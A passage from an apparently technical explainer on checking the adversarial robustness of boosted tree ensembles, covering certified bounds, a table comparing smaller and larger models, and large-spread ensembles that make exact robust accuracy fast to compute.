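Bounds are enough when the decision doesn't depend on the undecided rows. If the lender's policy requires a robust accuracy of 75%, the model passes because at least 76% of the rows are robust, and if it requires 90%, the model fails because at most 86% are. The bounds are inconclusive only for a requirement between 76% and 86%. For a single row, a certified lower bound above the required radius likewise makes the exact r* unnecessary. The multi-level method of Chen and colleagues can supply such bounds.

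A smaller model can reduce the number of undecided rows, usually at some cost in accuracy. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani trained boosted trees to predict whether two moving vehicles would collide, and checked 3,000 test rows at an L∞ radius of 0.05:

| Model | Accuracy | Robust rows | Time for all rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 trees of depth 15 | 96.0% | 33.8% | 511 seconds |
| 20 trees of depth 5 | 93.4% | 44.5% | 1 second |

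The smaller model was 2.6 points less accurate, but more of its rows were robust. However, the task has only six input features, and smaller models aren't always more robust. With random forests of depth 10, going from 25 trees to 20 slightly lowered the share of robust rows.

A restricted model, such as a large-spread ensemble, can remove the undecided rows. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* compares ordinary and large-spread boosted models on MNIST digits when an attacker can change any three pixels. Both models were 99% accurate without an attack. The solver could only bound the ordinary model's robust accuracy between 23% and 65%, while the large-spread model's was exactly 96%.

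Because the check is fast, a developer can also run it on every candidate model during tuning and use exact robust accuracy to choose among them. But some restricted models lose much more accuracy than this one, as the malware forest did. The developer must also choose the norm and the largest radius before training. If a regulator later asks about a larger radius, the fast check may no longer be exact, and the lender would then have to train a new model or go back to publishing bounds.
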